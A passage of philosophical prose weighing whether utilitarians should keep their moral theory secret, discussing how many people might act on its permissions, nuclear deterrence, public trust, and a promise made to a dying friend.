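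The weak point is the assumption that only 40 people would act on the permission, as Bankman-Fried did if Ellison's account is right. If 200 did, the loss would be 2,000 units, and secrecy would be better unless the chance of discovery was above 25%. Nobody knows how many would.

Some goods would disappear if everyone knew the theory, even if everyone behaved well. A country whose citizens openly agree that it would be wrong to retaliate after a nuclear attack will struggle to convince an enemy that it would retaliate. Ordinary trust might also suffer, because a utilitarian who teaches the criterion openly reveals the kind of opinion that lowered trust in the studies by Everett and colleagues.

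Suppose a dying friend asks Nora, an indirect utilitarian, to carry out a wish, and then asks what she believes about promises. If she is open about her theory, she has to say that she will keep her word, but that keeping it might be wrong if something better turned up. This answer would probably be enough for a friend who has watched her keep promises for thirty years, but probably not for a stranger who knew only her theory.
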